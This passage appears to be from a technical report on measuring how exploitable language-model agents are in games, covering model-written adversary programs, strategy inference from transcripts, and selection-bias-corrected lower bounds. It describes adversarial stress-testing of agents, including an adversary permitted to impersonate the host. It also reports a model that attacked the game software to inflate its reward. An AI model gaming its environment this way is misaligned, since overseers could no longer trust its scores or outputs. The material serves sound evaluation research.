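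Bachrach and colleagues used CodeLlama-7B, a small coding model, and ran the procedure 20 times, each time for five rounds starting from three programs. At the end, the original three had a combined weight of about one quarter in the equilibrium. If all eight programs had been equally good, the original three would have had a weight of three eighths. The new programs were therefore stronger than the old ones, but the comparison did not include opponents from outside the collection. Hennes and colleagues added revision based on results, used summaries and filters to shorten the prompts, and tested against outside opponents.

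### Results in rock-paper-scissors

For their first test, Hennes and colleagues used repeated rock-paper-scissors with 1,000 throws per match. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote programs over 20 iterations. The final mixture played 43 hand-written programs from past competitions, ranging from one that always throws rock to the competition winners. The table shows throws won minus throws lost per match. Most results are averages over five runs, though a more detailed listing gives three runs for the evolutionary variant.

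| Player | Average against the 43 programs | Worst loss to any of them |
|---|---|---|
| Written programs, evolutionary refinement | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Written programs, linear refinement | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Written programs, no refinement | 130.2 | 66.7 |
| PSRO with reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 |
| Language agent (Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters) | 193.2 | 67.2 |

All three sets of model-written programs had a much smaller worst loss than the reinforcement-learning baseline. The ranking of the three is less certain, because one's worst loss of 25.2 has a reported uncertainty of ±20.3. Two older learning methods had even smaller worst losses, at 8.6 and 16.3.

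The worst loss measures how well a player protects itself, and PSRO builds players to protect themselves. An adversary for a fixed target doesn't need that protection, so the study provides only indirect evidence about exploiting a particular agent. It shows that a language model can turn a description of an opponent into a working counter-strategy, but the opponents in the prompts were the method's own earlier programs.

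The row for Gemma 3 is closer to a tester's problem because the language model is the player under attack. At every throw, the Gemma 3 agent predicted the opponent's next move from the history and played the counter. The program that did best against it, predbot, won 67.2 more throws than it lost, or about 0.07 per throw. Predbot's author didn't write it to beat a language model, so a purpose-built adversary could probably win more. The most successful opponent also changed with the size of the model. Phasenbott did best against the versions with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, and halbot did best against the one with 4 billion.

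### Results in Leduc poker

The poker test included two opponents with obvious flaws. One always called, and the other always folded when it could. A third played an equilibrium strategy. Each match lasted 100 hands of Leduc hold'em, and the results are averages over three runs.

The best possible result against the two flawed players can be worked out by hand. In Hennes and colleagues' sample records, each player puts one unit into the pot before the cards are dealt. A player who always raises therefore wins one unit per hand from the player who always folds, or 100 per match. Against the player who always calls, a best response raises whenever its hand is more likely to win than to lose. This earns an average of 2.8 units per hand with a king, 1.2 with a queen and 0.4 with a jack, or about 147 per match.

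| Player | Against always calling | Against always folding | Against equilibrium play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 147 | 100 | 0 |
| Written programs, evolutionary refinement | 110.3 | 42.0 | −4.4 |
| Written programs, linear refinement | 83.8 | 57.3 | −9.8 |
| Written programs, no refinement | 99.7 | 41.0 | −19.6 |
| PSRO with reinforcement learning | 57.7 | 40.7 | −58.4 |
| Equilibrium strategy | 62.1 | 57.4 | 0 |

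The evolved programs earned three quarters of the maximum against the player who always calls, nearly twice as much as equilibrium play. They could do this without having seen that player before because they count how often the opponent folds, calls and raises, and adjust their betting during the match. They earned less than half of the maximum against the player who always folds, which was less than equilibrium play earned. A program written for that opponent would only need to raise every time, but the language model writing it would have to know or work out that the opponent always folds.

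### Inferring a strategy from transcripts

A language agent has no source code that shows its strategy. Its behavior comes from its weights and prompt, and even a tester who can read the prompt has to observe how the agent follows it. The model that writes the adversary therefore works from transcripts, which cover only the situations that earlier opponents created. If every earlier opponent made concessions, the transcripts don't show how the agent responds to one that makes none.

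Poker researchers faced the same gap before language models. *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm) describes a program that estimates an opponent's strategy by combining a precomputed equilibrium strategy with the opponent's observed action frequencies. The program plays a best response to this estimate and updates both as the match continues. The equilibrium fills in for situations the program hasn't seen yet. For a language agent in a bargaining game, the recorded behavior of similar agents could serve the same purpose.

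Suppose the target plays the split of 100, with a cost of 30 for each side, and the adversary moves first. In the transcripts, the target demands 80 units for itself, then 65, then 55. The ordinary opponent accepts 55 on turn 7 and keeps 45, for a surplus of 15. Before accepting, this opponent had raised its own offer by 15 units and then by 10. At least three hypotheses fit these transcripts, and each predicts different behavior toward an opponent who never concedes:

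| Hypothesis | Predicted demands on turns 2, 4, 6 and 8 |
|---|---|
| The target gives up a third of the distance to a private limit of 35 each time | 80, 65, 55, 48 |
| Its concessions shrink by five units each time, from 15 to 10 to 5 to 0 | 80, 65, 55, 50 |
| It concedes as much as its opponent just conceded | 80, 80, 80, 80 |

The limit of 35 in the first hypothesis is extrapolated from only two concessions in the transcripts, both of which followed a concession by the opponent. If each concession is two thirds of the previous one, they add up to 15/(1 − 2/3) = 45 in the long run, and 80 − 45 = 35. A language model could easily report this limit as a fact about the target, since the arithmetic is correct and the explanation sounds natural.

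A short program can test all three hypotheses. It offers the target 10 units on every turn and accepts the target's demand on turn 9, its last chance, if that leaves more than its cost of 30:

```python
def act(turn, target_demand):
    if turn == 9 and target_demand < 70:
        return "accept"
    return "offer 10"
```

If the target follows the first hypothesis, the program accepts a demand of 48 and earns 52 − 30 = 22. Under the second it earns 20, and under the third it earns nothing because the target keeps demanding 80. The first two payoffs are close, so the tester should also compare the target's demands with those each hypothesis predicts. Twenty episodes require at most 100 replies from the target and provide up to 80 demands to compare.

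If the demands match the first hypothesis, the model can revise the program to make a final offer on turn 9 instead of accepting. An offer of 36 earns 34 if the target does accept anything above 35. But a refusal earns nothing, and accepting would have earned 22, so the revision helps only if the target accepts the offer more than 22/34 of the time, or about 65%. If it accepts in only 11 of 20 episodes, the average is 18.7, which is worse than accepting. An offer of 40 that the target accepts in 17 of 20 episodes averages 25.5.

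The last result also corrects the diagnosis. The target's demands fall as if its limit were 35, but it often refuses 36, so its demands and its acceptances don't follow the same rule. A tester who looked only at the payoff would know that 40 is a better offer than 36, but not why. The lead over the first program's 22 is also small, so the tester would need more episodes to confirm it.

### Combining code with free text

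The program above never sends a message, so it would miss any weakness that depends on persuasion. The simplest way to add messages is to let the code set the offers and have a language model write the text. On each turn, the code returns an offer and, if useful, a purpose for the message, such as justifying a refusal. The language model writes the message from these and the conversation so far. The game software takes the offer directly from the code, so the model can't change it. A simple check can reject any message that mentions a different number.

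This division of labor makes it easy to play the same offers with different messages, or with none, to measure how much persuasion adds. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* goes further by having a game solver choose the high-level instructions for the model that writes the dialogue.

Interpreting the target's messages is harder for code than sending its own. A program that only looks for numbers would treat "I could live with 45" and "45 is out of the question" as the same signal. A second language model can sort each message into one of a few fixed categories, such as a firm refusal, a hint of flexibility or a question, and the code can then act on the category. These labels lose detail and can be wrong, so the tester should check a sample by hand before blaming the strategy for a bad result.

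There is little direct evidence on how well model-written programs handle conversation. Hennes and colleagues tested rock-paper-scissors and poker, and Bachrach and colleagues tested checkers, but none of these games includes messages. These games are also well suited to programs that learn during play. The best rock-paper-scissors program combines 32 ways of predicting the next throw and weights those that have worked recently more heavily. It can try many hypotheses in 1,000 throws, whereas a bargaining episode may end after three or four replies from the target. A bargaining program therefore depends much more on what the model learned from the transcripts beforehand.

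### What the model learns from each attempt

The first strategy a language model proposes is often poor. Kempinski and colleagues asked Llama-2-70B, an older open-weight model, to play Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide troops among battlefields and whoever wins more battlefields wins. Of the 13 allocations the model favored, 12 were easy to beat. The two most frequent left two battlefields empty and so could draw at best. Asking the model to reason about its opponent first helped somewhat but didn't produce consistently strong play.

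The results improved when software tested the model's proposals. Kempinski and colleagues' procedure builds strategies in levels. At each level, the model repeatedly receives a possible opponent move and proposes a response. The proposals that do best in simulated games form the strategy for the next level. In one version, the model responds only to the previous level. In another, it responds to a mixture of all earlier levels, and in the third, to an equilibrium among the strategies found so far.

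The version that looked only at the previous level produced strategies that cycled every three levels. Each strategy beat the one before it but could lose to an earlier one. This version's exploitability in Colonel Blotto was 1, the highest possible, compared with 0.22 and 0.27 for the other two versions. It also achieved the highest single payoff of the three. That combination is a problem for a general player but acceptable for an adversary. The experiments were easier than testing a language agent in that the model was told the opponent's move and didn't have to infer it. Each game also consisted of one simultaneous choice, without messages.

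A score shows whether a strategy worked but may not show how to improve it. In the split of 100, a program that always gets an even split earns a surplus of 20. A program that demands 90 and succeeds a third of the time earns the same average surplus (60/3). The first should probably demand more and the second less, but a model given only the average can't distinguish them. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, calls this problem feedback aliasing.

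Gallego tested richer feedback in two simulated worlds where ten agents all run the same model-written program. In Cleanup, the agents must keep a river clean so that apples can grow. The group earns too little if too few or too many agents clean, and the average reward doesn't show which happened. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a program and revised it three times. Depending on the condition, they saw either the reward alone or the reward plus measures of the group's total output, equality, how long resources lasted, and how much of the time agents remained active.

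| Game and model | Output with reward only | Output with richer feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 | 2.75 |
| Cleanup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Gathering, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Gathering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47 | 3.53 |

The extra measures helped in Cleanup but made almost no difference in Gathering, a game about collecting apples without getting in each other's way. According to Gallego, this is because the reward in Gathering already shows which way to improve. Each condition had only three runs, and the results for Gemini in Cleanup overlap, ranging from 1.16 to 2.57 with the reward only and from 1.44 to 3.49 with richer feedback. The programs were also meant to cooperate with copies of themselves, so the study didn't test whether such feedback produces better adversaries.

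A tester can give feedback to the model writing the strategies with little extra work, because the game software already records what is needed. For a bargaining adversary, useful feedback includes the acceptance rate for each offer, the target's demand on each turn, the turn on which each deal closed, and a few complete transcripts. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, Kuang, Rong and colleagues similarly refine Python programs for Atari games using records of how the programs ran and feedback in ordinary language.

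Gallego also compared code revision with the prompt optimizer GEPA, using Gemini and a matched computing budget. In Cleanup, GEPA saw only the reward and reached 0.77, while code revision under the same condition reached 1.79, more than twice as much. Gallego instead contrasts GEPA's score with the 2.75 that code revision reached with richer feedback, which is a less fair comparison. The programs could read the full state of the game and use ready-made pathfinding functions, which help more on a map than in a negotiation.

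### Strategies that ignore the target

A language model may write a standard strategy learned in training, whatever the transcripts contain. Hennes and colleagues tested this by leaving information about the opponents out of the prompt. Without refinement, the resulting programs averaged 135.3 against the competition pool, about the same as the 130.2 averaged by programs written with descriptions of their opponents. But their worst loss was 614.2, compared with 66.7 for the programs written with descriptions. A good average therefore doesn't show that the model used the information about its opponents.

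The tester can run the same comparison against a single target. The model writes one set of programs from the rules and the transcripts, and a control set from the rules alone, with the same number of attempts and the same scoring. If the control programs earn as much, the transcripts added nothing, and the payoff doesn't support the stated weakness. The payoff still counts toward the lower bound, because an adversary may win for reasons its author misunderstood.

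The best rock-paper-scissors program predicts the target's most likely throw and plays the move that beats it. This is a sensible standard strategy, but it is not always a best response. Against a target that is equally likely to throw paper or scissors, the best response is scissors, which averages 0.5. A program that picks one of the two throws at random and counters it would play rock half of the time. Rock wins and loses equally often here, so the program would average only 0.25. The prompt may have encouraged this approach, since its stated goal was to win as often as possible and it didn't mention losses.

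Tournaments between model-written programs have a similar limitation. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had language models write poker programs in five stages of refinement, then entered the programs in six-player tournaments. Claude 4 Sonnet came first, and the better models tended to write programs with a balanced or aggressive style. Because the programs had to do well against a whole field, the results show which models can write a competent poker player, but not which could find a flaw in one particular opponent.

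### Faulty code and misleading comments

Small changes to a program can have large effects. For example, reversing one comparison sign can make a program that accepts good offers accept only bad ones. Sadmine's (2024) dissertation on game-playing programs describes the space of possible programs as very large and discontinuous, and uses language models to supply starting points for the search. A good starting point helps, but a tester can't assume that a program close to a successful one will also succeed.

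Gallego checks each program the model writes for forbidden operations, such as file or network access, and runs it for 50 steps. If the program fails, the model receives the error message and can try again, with up to three attempts. This procedure catches crashes, but not a program that runs without errors and plays the wrong strategy. Programs that fall back on a default move when something unexpected happens are especially misleading. For example, if the adversary refuses every offer it can't interpret, its low payoff may look like evidence that the target is robust. The tester should log each use of the default move and discard the result if the program used it often.

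Mistakes in the prompt can also end up in the code. In Hennes and colleagues' poker experiment, the rules in the prompt require one player to start by paying one unit and the other to pay two, but in the prompt's sample records both pay one. One line of the published program assumes the larger payment, so the program counts some free checks as calls. The error probably does little harm here, but a similar mistake about costs or deadlines could ruin a bargaining adversary.

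One of the method's main attractions is readable code, which lets the tester see what the adversary does. The comments in that code are less reliable. Hennes and colleagues report that their poker programs use a "bravery" parameter to adjust how aggressively they bet, but in the published program with the best average result, the word appears only in the comments and no such parameter exists. The program adapts by counting the opponent's past actions. A tester should therefore treat a comment about the target's weakness as a hypothesis to test against the code and the transcripts.

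An exploit program may also attack the game software instead of the target. Gallego gave Claude Opus 4.6 an adversarial prompt and let its programs modify the object that represented the game. The model found five attacks, which raised the reward by up to 59 times. Gallego found no cheating by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro in the ordinary experiments, but an instruction to find exploits is much closer to the adversarial prompt than to the ordinary ones. The adversary's code should therefore run in a separate process that receives only the player's legal observations and returns only a move. This separation also prevents the code from reading the target's private information.

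## Measuring the chosen adversary's gain

Each of the three methods ends by picking the candidate that scored best. Luck usually inflates that score, so it can't serve as a lower bound, and the tester has to measure the candidate's true expected payoff separately.

### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a search tries 60 candidates that are all equally good. Each plays five episodes, and its payoff varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 20. A candidate's average then has a standard error of 20/√5 ≈ 8.9. The search picks the highest of the 60 averages. *What is the value of experimentation & measurement?* (2019) uses an approximation by Blom for the expected size of such ranked values. For the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution, it gives

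κ ≈ Φ⁻¹((K − 0.4)/(K + 0.2))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For K = 60, κ is about 2.3, so the winner's score is too high by 2.3 × 8.9 ≈ 21 points on average.

An error of this size can push a supposed lower bound above the true worst case. If every candidate truly earns 30 in the split of 100, and no possible adversary can earn more than 35, the winner will score about 51, which is above 40, so the target seems to accept losing deals on average when it doesn't. A 95% lower confidence limit calculated from the same five episodes doesn't fix this, since 51 − 1.645 × 8.9 ≈ 36 is still more than any adversary can earn.

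The bias doesn't require a normal distribution. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives it from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages.

Real candidates differ in quality, which reduces the bias. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. Let e be the standard error of each score and s the standard deviation of the candidates' true payoffs. If both vary normally and the errors are independent, then

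expected overstatement = κ × e²/√(s² + e²)

With s = 10 in the example above, the winner scores about 31 points above the average candidate. About 17 of those points are real and the other 14 are luck. Playing 20 episodes per candidate instead of five would reduce the part due to luck to about 4 points.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in a loop much like a prompt search. Qwen models wrote four versions of their own instructions at a time, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 percentage points above the accuracy on 600 questions the loop had never used. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. With 16 questions, the validation scores of GEPA, the prompt optimizer that reads transcripts, overstated its gains by up to 26 points.

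These loops reused the same questions in every round, so an instruction could adapt to them. An adversary search has the same problem if it keeps replaying the same card deals or price limits.

### Scoring on held-out episodes

The remedy is to measure the winner again on episodes that had no influence on the choice:

1. Run the search. If the budget allows, replay the top few candidates on new episodes, then choose one.
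2. Freeze the chosen adversary, including its instruction, weights or code and its sampling settings. Fix the reference value, the number of held-out episodes and the treatment of malformed replies.
3. Play the held-out episodes with new random seeds and newly drawn private information.
4. Report the average gain over the reference value and a one-sided lower confidence limit.

The search may use general knowledge of the held-out episodes, such as the range of possible price limits. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) gives its optimizer the features of the test cases but not their outcomes, and notes that this is enough to avoid the bias.

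The replays in step 1 can't also serve as the final score, because they helped choose the winner. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), which searches for reward functions for learning agents, shows how much a second round can change the results. The best candidate from an evolutionary search scored 0.707 on three seeds per task, while the best from random search scored 0.610. On ten new seeds, no evolutionary finalist scored above 0.596, and the best random-search finalist scored 0.632. The scores of all three evolutionary finalists fell, as expected from selection bias, but those of all three random-search finalists rose. Selection bias alone doesn't explain that rise, so the new seeds may have differed in difficulty. The paper also notes that the second round was used to select the winners, so its scores aren't fully independent of the choice either.

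If the tester resumes the search after a disappointing held-out result, those held-out episodes become part of the search, and the tester needs new ones to measure the next adversary.

### The lower limit and the number of episodes

Held-out scoring removes the bias but not the noise. Hu and Tang found that comparing two instructions on 64 unused questions was right on average, while a single comparison was typically off by about 6 points. A lower bound therefore needs a confidence limit. For n independent held-out episodes with average gain x̄ and standard deviation s,

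lower limit = x̄ − t × s/√n

where t is the one-sided 95% value from Student's t distribution, about 1.73 for 20 episodes and 1.65 for several hundred. A limit calculated this way will be above the true gain about 5% of the time. It is one-sided because the claim is that the target can lose at least this much.

Wang and colleagues scored each optimized adversary on 20 fresh episodes, so selection bias doesn't affect their final figures. The intervals they printed are misplaced, but we can calculate a lower limit on GPT-5.2's average loss in the split of 100. Its 13 losing deals and seven refusals give an average loss of 13.1 units per episode with a standard deviation of about 9.9, which puts the limit at 13.1 − 1.73 × 9.9/√20 ≈ 9.3.

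The formula fails when every payoff is the same. In the joint project, the adversary earned 70 from GPT-OSS-120B in all 20 episodes. The standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives a lower limit of 70. But an adversary that succeeds 86.1% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row, since 0.861²⁰ ≈ 0.05. If the adversary earns 0 when it fails, the lower limit is 0.861 × 70 ≈ 60.

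Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit that holds for any payoffs between known bounds a and b:

lower limit = x̄ − (b − a) × √(ln 20/(2n))

With 100 episodes and payoffs between 0 and 70, this subtracts 8.6 points, while the t formula subtracts 3.3 if the standard deviation is 20. The wider margin is worth using when the sample may be missing a rare bad outcome.

To plan the number of episodes, the tester needs the standard deviation σ, which the search episodes can supply, and the smallest gain δ worth detecting. For an 80% chance that the lower limit ends up above the reference value,

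n ≈ ((1.645 + 0.842) × σ/δ)²

With σ = 20, detecting a gain of 10 takes about 25 episodes, a gain of 5 takes 99, and a gain of 2 takes 619. At five target replies per episode, 99 episodes use at most 495 replies, far fewer than the search uses.

If the reference is an unoptimized opponent's score, that score has sampling error too. The standard error of the difference is then √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where the subscripts refer to the two opponents.

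### Held-out scoring in matching pennies

Foster used the same idea in his November 2026 matching-pennies study. For each prompt, he used a random half of the replies to pick the opponent's action and the other half to score it.

Using separate replies to choose and score the action matters even against a perfect player. In the symmetric version of the game, the opponent earns 2 units for winning and 1 for losing, so a model that plays perfectly, by flipping a fair coin, limits the opponent to an average of 1.5. If Foster had chosen and scored the action on the same ten replies, the opponent would have seemed to average 1.62, a gain of 8%. With 40 replies, the false gain would still be 4%.

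Foster collected 10 replies per prompt from the commercial models (Haiku, Luna and Gemini) and 40 from the others. The table gives the opponent's gain as a percentage of its equilibrium payoff, with 95% intervals in parentheses. The last column gives bounds on what an opponent could gain if it knew the model's true choice probabilities for each prompt.

| Model | Without randomizer | With randomizer | Fully informed opponent, with randomizer |
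|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5 (20.2 to 22.8) | 3.9 (2.1 to 5.8) | 0 to 9.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1 (21.3 to 26.9) | 11.1 (8.9 to 13.3) | 6.3 to 16.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2 (53.4 to 59.0) | 13.7 (10.1 to 17.3) | 8.7 to 18.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 (20.1 to 31.4) | −1.5 (−7.3 to 4.3) | 0 to 14.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 (17.9 to 29.3) | 3.7 (−1.9 to 9.3) | 0 to 18.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 (13.3 to 18.5) | 6.6 (4.0 to 9.2) | 0 to 15.5 |

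The 3.9% gain against Qwen3.8 is about as large as the false gain a coin-flipper would show without the split, but Foster used the split, so the figure is evidence of a real weakness. For Haiku, the gain fell from 25.8% to −1.5%. The estimate can be negative because an opponent that has seen only five replies can pick the worse action. An opponent that knew the probabilities would never do so, and Haiku could still lose up to 14.3% to it. Such bounds are feasible because the opponent has only two actions to compare.

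Foster notes that he defined these analyses after reading the replies. The split prevents a lucky set of replies from determining the opponent's action, but the replies could still have influenced which analyses he ran. This is a minor concern for the gains without a randomizer, which are large for every model. It matters more for a result like the 3.9%, which researchers could check with a new set of replies.

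### Variation between episodes, training runs and model versions

Repeating a test gives a different score each time, and more episodes don't fix every cause. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of noise in language-model tests. A model can answer the same question differently each time, and another set of questions could be easier or harder. In a game, the starting position (the cards, price limits and seats) takes the place of the question:

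variance between episodes = variance between starting positions + average variance within a starting position

A tester can estimate the last term by playing several episodes from each of a few starting positions. For the held-out score, a new starting position in every episode is better, because replaying an old one reduces only the noise from the replies.

Training runs add another layer. Two runs with different seeds produce two different adversaries, and thousands of episodes with one of them reveal nothing about the other. For R runs scored on n episodes each, the average score over all runs has

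variance = σ²(runs)/R + σ²(episodes)/(R × n)

Suppose the standard deviation is 10 between runs and 20 between episodes. Three runs of 100 episodes each give a standard error of 5.9, and increasing each run to 1,000 episodes lowers it only to 5.8. Ten runs of 30 episodes each lower it to 3.4 with the same 300 episodes as the first plan. The tester can estimate the variance between runs by subtracting σ²(episodes)/n from the variance of the run averages, where n is the number of episodes per run.

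The average over runs describes how well the training method usually works. For a lower bound on the target's losses, only the best run matters, but picking it adds another selection step. The tester can pick it using separate episodes before the held-out test. Alternatively, the tester can calculate a lower bound for every run at a higher confidence level and report the highest bound. With three runs, each bound would use 98.3% confidence, which raises the standard-error multiplier from 1.65 to 2.13.

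A hosted model may also change between the search and the held-out test, or during the test. Spreading the episodes over several days helps detect this. If each day has 50 episodes with a standard deviation of 20 points, a day's average has a standard error of 2.8, and the difference between two days has a standard error of 4. A 12-point gap between two days would therefore be hard to explain by chance. If the adversary also runs on a hosted model, the change could be in the adversary instead of the target. A simple scripted opponent makes a good control because its play can't change. If its score against the target shifts too, the target has probably changed, and the tester should report results for each version separately instead of averaging them.

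### Shared seeds and swapped roles

When the tester compares two opponents, both should play from the same starting positions. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

and shared starting positions raise the covariance. Consider single rounds of Trust-and-Split, the coin-dividing game, with two simple opponents. The honest one earns 100 with a winning hand and 0 with a losing one. The other always gets the target to give up all ten coins, so it earns 100 or 10. The true difference is 5 points per round. With separate hands, a standard error of 1 for this difference requires 4,525 rounds for each opponent. With the same hands it requires 25, because the difference is always either 0 or 10.

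Real savings are smaller because the target's replies also vary. Sida Wang estimates that two models need to differ by about 11 percentage points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for a significant result if the comparison ignores that they answered the same questions. Pairing the comparison by question lowers this to about 8 points, and also averaging several answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4. In most of the tests he examined, after pairing, variation among answers to the same question was larger than variation between questions. Repeated play from the same starting positions is therefore useful for comparing two opponents, but not for a single held-out score.

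In a card game, the tester can largely cancel the advantage of a better hand by dealing the same cards twice and swapping seats, so that the adversary and the target each get the better hand once. The two episodes are then no longer independent, so the tester should average them and count each pair as one observation in the formula for the lower limit. In a sale, swapping roles requires a second adversary, because an instruction optimized for buying won't suit a seller.

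The tester should still report each role separately. Foster's figure of 13.7% for Nemotron averages over both roles and three versions of the game, which differ in the size of one prize for the player who wants to match. Almost all of the gain comes from the version with the largest prize, when Nemotron plays the role that wants to differ. At equilibrium, that player chooses the first action 12.5% of the time, but Nemotron chose it 30.6% of the time. Against these frequencies, an opponent who always plays the action with the large prize earns about 68% more than at equilibrium. When Nemotron played the other role, an opponent could gain only about 2% from its overall frequencies.

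### Tracking confidence during play

Some testers will want to check the result as episodes finish and stop once it is clear. But an ordinary confidence limit is valid only if the number of episodes is fixed in advance. If testers recalculate it after every episode and stop at the first favorable value, the chance of a false result is well above 5%.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives an interval after every observation, and with 95% probability all of the intervals contain the true value at the same time. The poker agent in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* uses such sequences to decide when it has enough evidence to exploit an opponent. It begins with near-equilibrium play and counts the opponent's actions in 30 categories, such as how often the opponent raises with a certain card. The margin on each side of an observed frequency after n observations is

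w = (1.7/n) × √(v × (ln ln 2v + 0.72 × ln(5.2/α))), with v = n/4

where α is the allowed error rate, here 0.05 divided among the 30 categories. The agent treats a habit as real only when the whole interval is more than 0.10 away from the equilibrium frequency. It then assumes the smallest deviation that the interval allows, and calculates a response to that cautious model of the opponent.

After 100 observations, w is about 0.23, so an observed frequency must differ from equilibrium by more than 0.33. After 1,000 observations, a difference of just over 0.17 is enough. This agrees with the paper's estimate that confirming a shift from 10% to 28% takes on the order of 1,000 observations. A match of 800 hands supplies only 40 to 155 observations for each type of situation. Of 12 opponents with small deviations spread over many situations, the agent found enough evidence to exploit one within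 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000.

"Certify" in the title refers to the agent's own risk. Before it uses a new strategy, the agent calculates how much that strategy could lose to a best response, and rejects it if the loss could exceed 0.15 chips per hand. The certificate doesn't guarantee a gain. Against the main set of 24 scripted opponents, the agent gained an average of 0.209 chips per hand late in the match, while a best response to them would have gained 1.169. None of the opponents was a language model.

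A tester can apply the same formula to held-out payoffs. With α = 0.05 and payoffs between 0 and 70, the margin after 100 episodes is 70 × 0.184 ≈ 12.9 points. Hoeffding's inequality gave 8.6 for a number of episodes fixed in advance, so being able to stop at any time widens the margin by about 50%. Stopping early can still reduce the number of target replies needed when the gain is large. If the adversary averages 60 and the reference value is 40, the lower limit passes the reference after about 40 episodes.

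### A model results line

To compare two results, a reader needs to know what each tester measured and how hard they searched. The following line uses invented numbers for a prompt search in the split of 100. Its reference value is an adversary surplus of 40, above which the target loses on average. The gain can be far below the worst case if the search missed better adversaries.

> The target was model X, version of October 1, 2026, with the recorded system prompt, low reasoning effort, temperature 1, no tools and no memory between episodes. The adversary had access only to messages and payoffs, and was allowed to impersonate the host. We ran three independent searches and chose the best adversary on separate episodes. The budget was at most 18,000 target replies for the searches, 1,500 for choosing among their winners and 1,000 for the final score. The chosen adversary's held-out gain was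 12.0 per episode over 200 episodes, with a one-sided 95% lower limit of 9.7, counting malformed replies as refusals. The reference value was an adversary surplus of 40.

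## How far the measured gain can fall short of the worst case

The invented results line above supports a gain of at least 9.7 units per episode over the reference value. The rules cap the adversary's surplus at 70, which is 30 above that reference, so the best possible gain is between 9.7 and 30. Running more held-out episodes can't lower the upper end, because they measure only the adversary that the tester found.

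### Two sources of the shortfall

Let σ̂ be the adversary that a method returns and C its adversary class. The shortfall is the difference between what a best response would earn and what σ̂ earns, and it splits into two parts:

(max over all σ of U(σ, τ)) − U(σ̂, τ) = [(max over all σ of U(σ, τ)) − (max over σ in C of U(σ, τ))] + [(max over σ in C of U(σ, τ)) − U(σ̂, τ)]

Both brackets are nonnegative. The first is the class gap, the loss from searching only in C, and the second is the search gap, the loss from not finding the best member of C.

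The rock-paper-scissors player that cycles through rock, paper, rock, scissors loses 1.0 per round to a best response. An adversary that can only repeat one throw earns at most 0.25, by playing paper, so its class gap is 0.75. If the search settles on rock, which earns 0, it adds a search gap of 0.25. A longer search can recover only that 0.25. Letting the adversary remember the target's last throw reduces the class gap to 0.25.

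In a prompt search, the search gap is probably larger than the class gap. A capable model can carry out many different strategies described in plain words, but Wang and colleagues' search scored at most 60 instructions. The class gap matters when the model can't or won't do what a best response requires, such as predicting a pattern over a thousand throws or telling an outright lie. It also matters when the tester deliberately narrows the class, as *EvoEmo* does by varying only the buyer's emotions.

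Reinforcement learning usually searches an even larger class, since training can change everything the model writes, so the search gap should dominate there too. In poker, for example, a best response to a player who always calls mostly has to bet the hands that are more likely to win than lose. Timbers and colleagues' network could surely represent such a strategy, yet it recovered only 69% of the exact figure. Their adversary also failed to beat the better-trained versions of a chess agent, and they suggest starting it from a network that has already learned to predict the results of the agent's games against itself.

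When a model writes the adversary as a program, the main source of the shortfall depends on the game. In a game with free text, the class gap can be most of the shortfall, because a program that sends no messages can't exploit a weakness to persuasion however long the model revises it. In a game without messages, a short program can often express a best response, and the shortfall then depends on whether the model finds that program.

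Testers have to judge how much of the shortfall comes from the adversary's strategy class and how much from the search within it, because nobody can calculate the maximum over all strategies for an agent that reads free text. They can check that judgment by moving a strategy from one class to another. Suppose a program earns 52 from the target and a prompted adversary earns 45. The tester writes the program's plan into an instruction and has the prompted model play it. If the model follows the plan and earns 52, its class already contained a strategy worth 52, and the prompt search fell short of the best strategy in that class by at least 7. If the model keeps departing from the plan, the class may not contain the strategy.

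### Calibration on games with exact answers

In a small game, a computer can calculate the best response, so the tester can measure the whole shortfall. Timbers and colleagues did this in 2020 for their learned adversary, which combines tree search with reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of the best response's gain that the adversary achieved. In some runs the adversary stored a separate value for every situation in a lookup table, and in others it estimated the values with a neural network.

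| Game | Target | Lookup table | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | Plays at random | 97% | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | Learned player | – | 97% |
| Leduc hold'em | Plays at random | 99.6% | 86% |
| Leduc hold'em | Learned player | – | 93% |

The adversary came close to the exact answer in every case. Switching from a table to a network lowered the result by 14 percentage points in Leduc, a game small enough for a table to hold every situation. The drop is likely to be greater in games too large for a table. Timbers and colleagues also gave the search the target's exact move probabilities and the exact odds of each hidden hand. An adversary that sees only a language agent's replies has neither, so these percentages are optimistic estimates of what it would recover.

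A tester can calibrate the three methods on a language agent in the same way by having it play Kuhn poker. The game has three cards and only 12 information states across both seats. If the agent answers 400 times in each state, for a total of 4,800 replies, every estimated betting probability has a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. The tester can then compute a nearly exact best response from these probabilities, run each method without giving it the probabilities, and compare the results. This tests the methods on weaknesses the agent actually has, but not on weaknesses to persuasion, because Kuhn poker has no messages.

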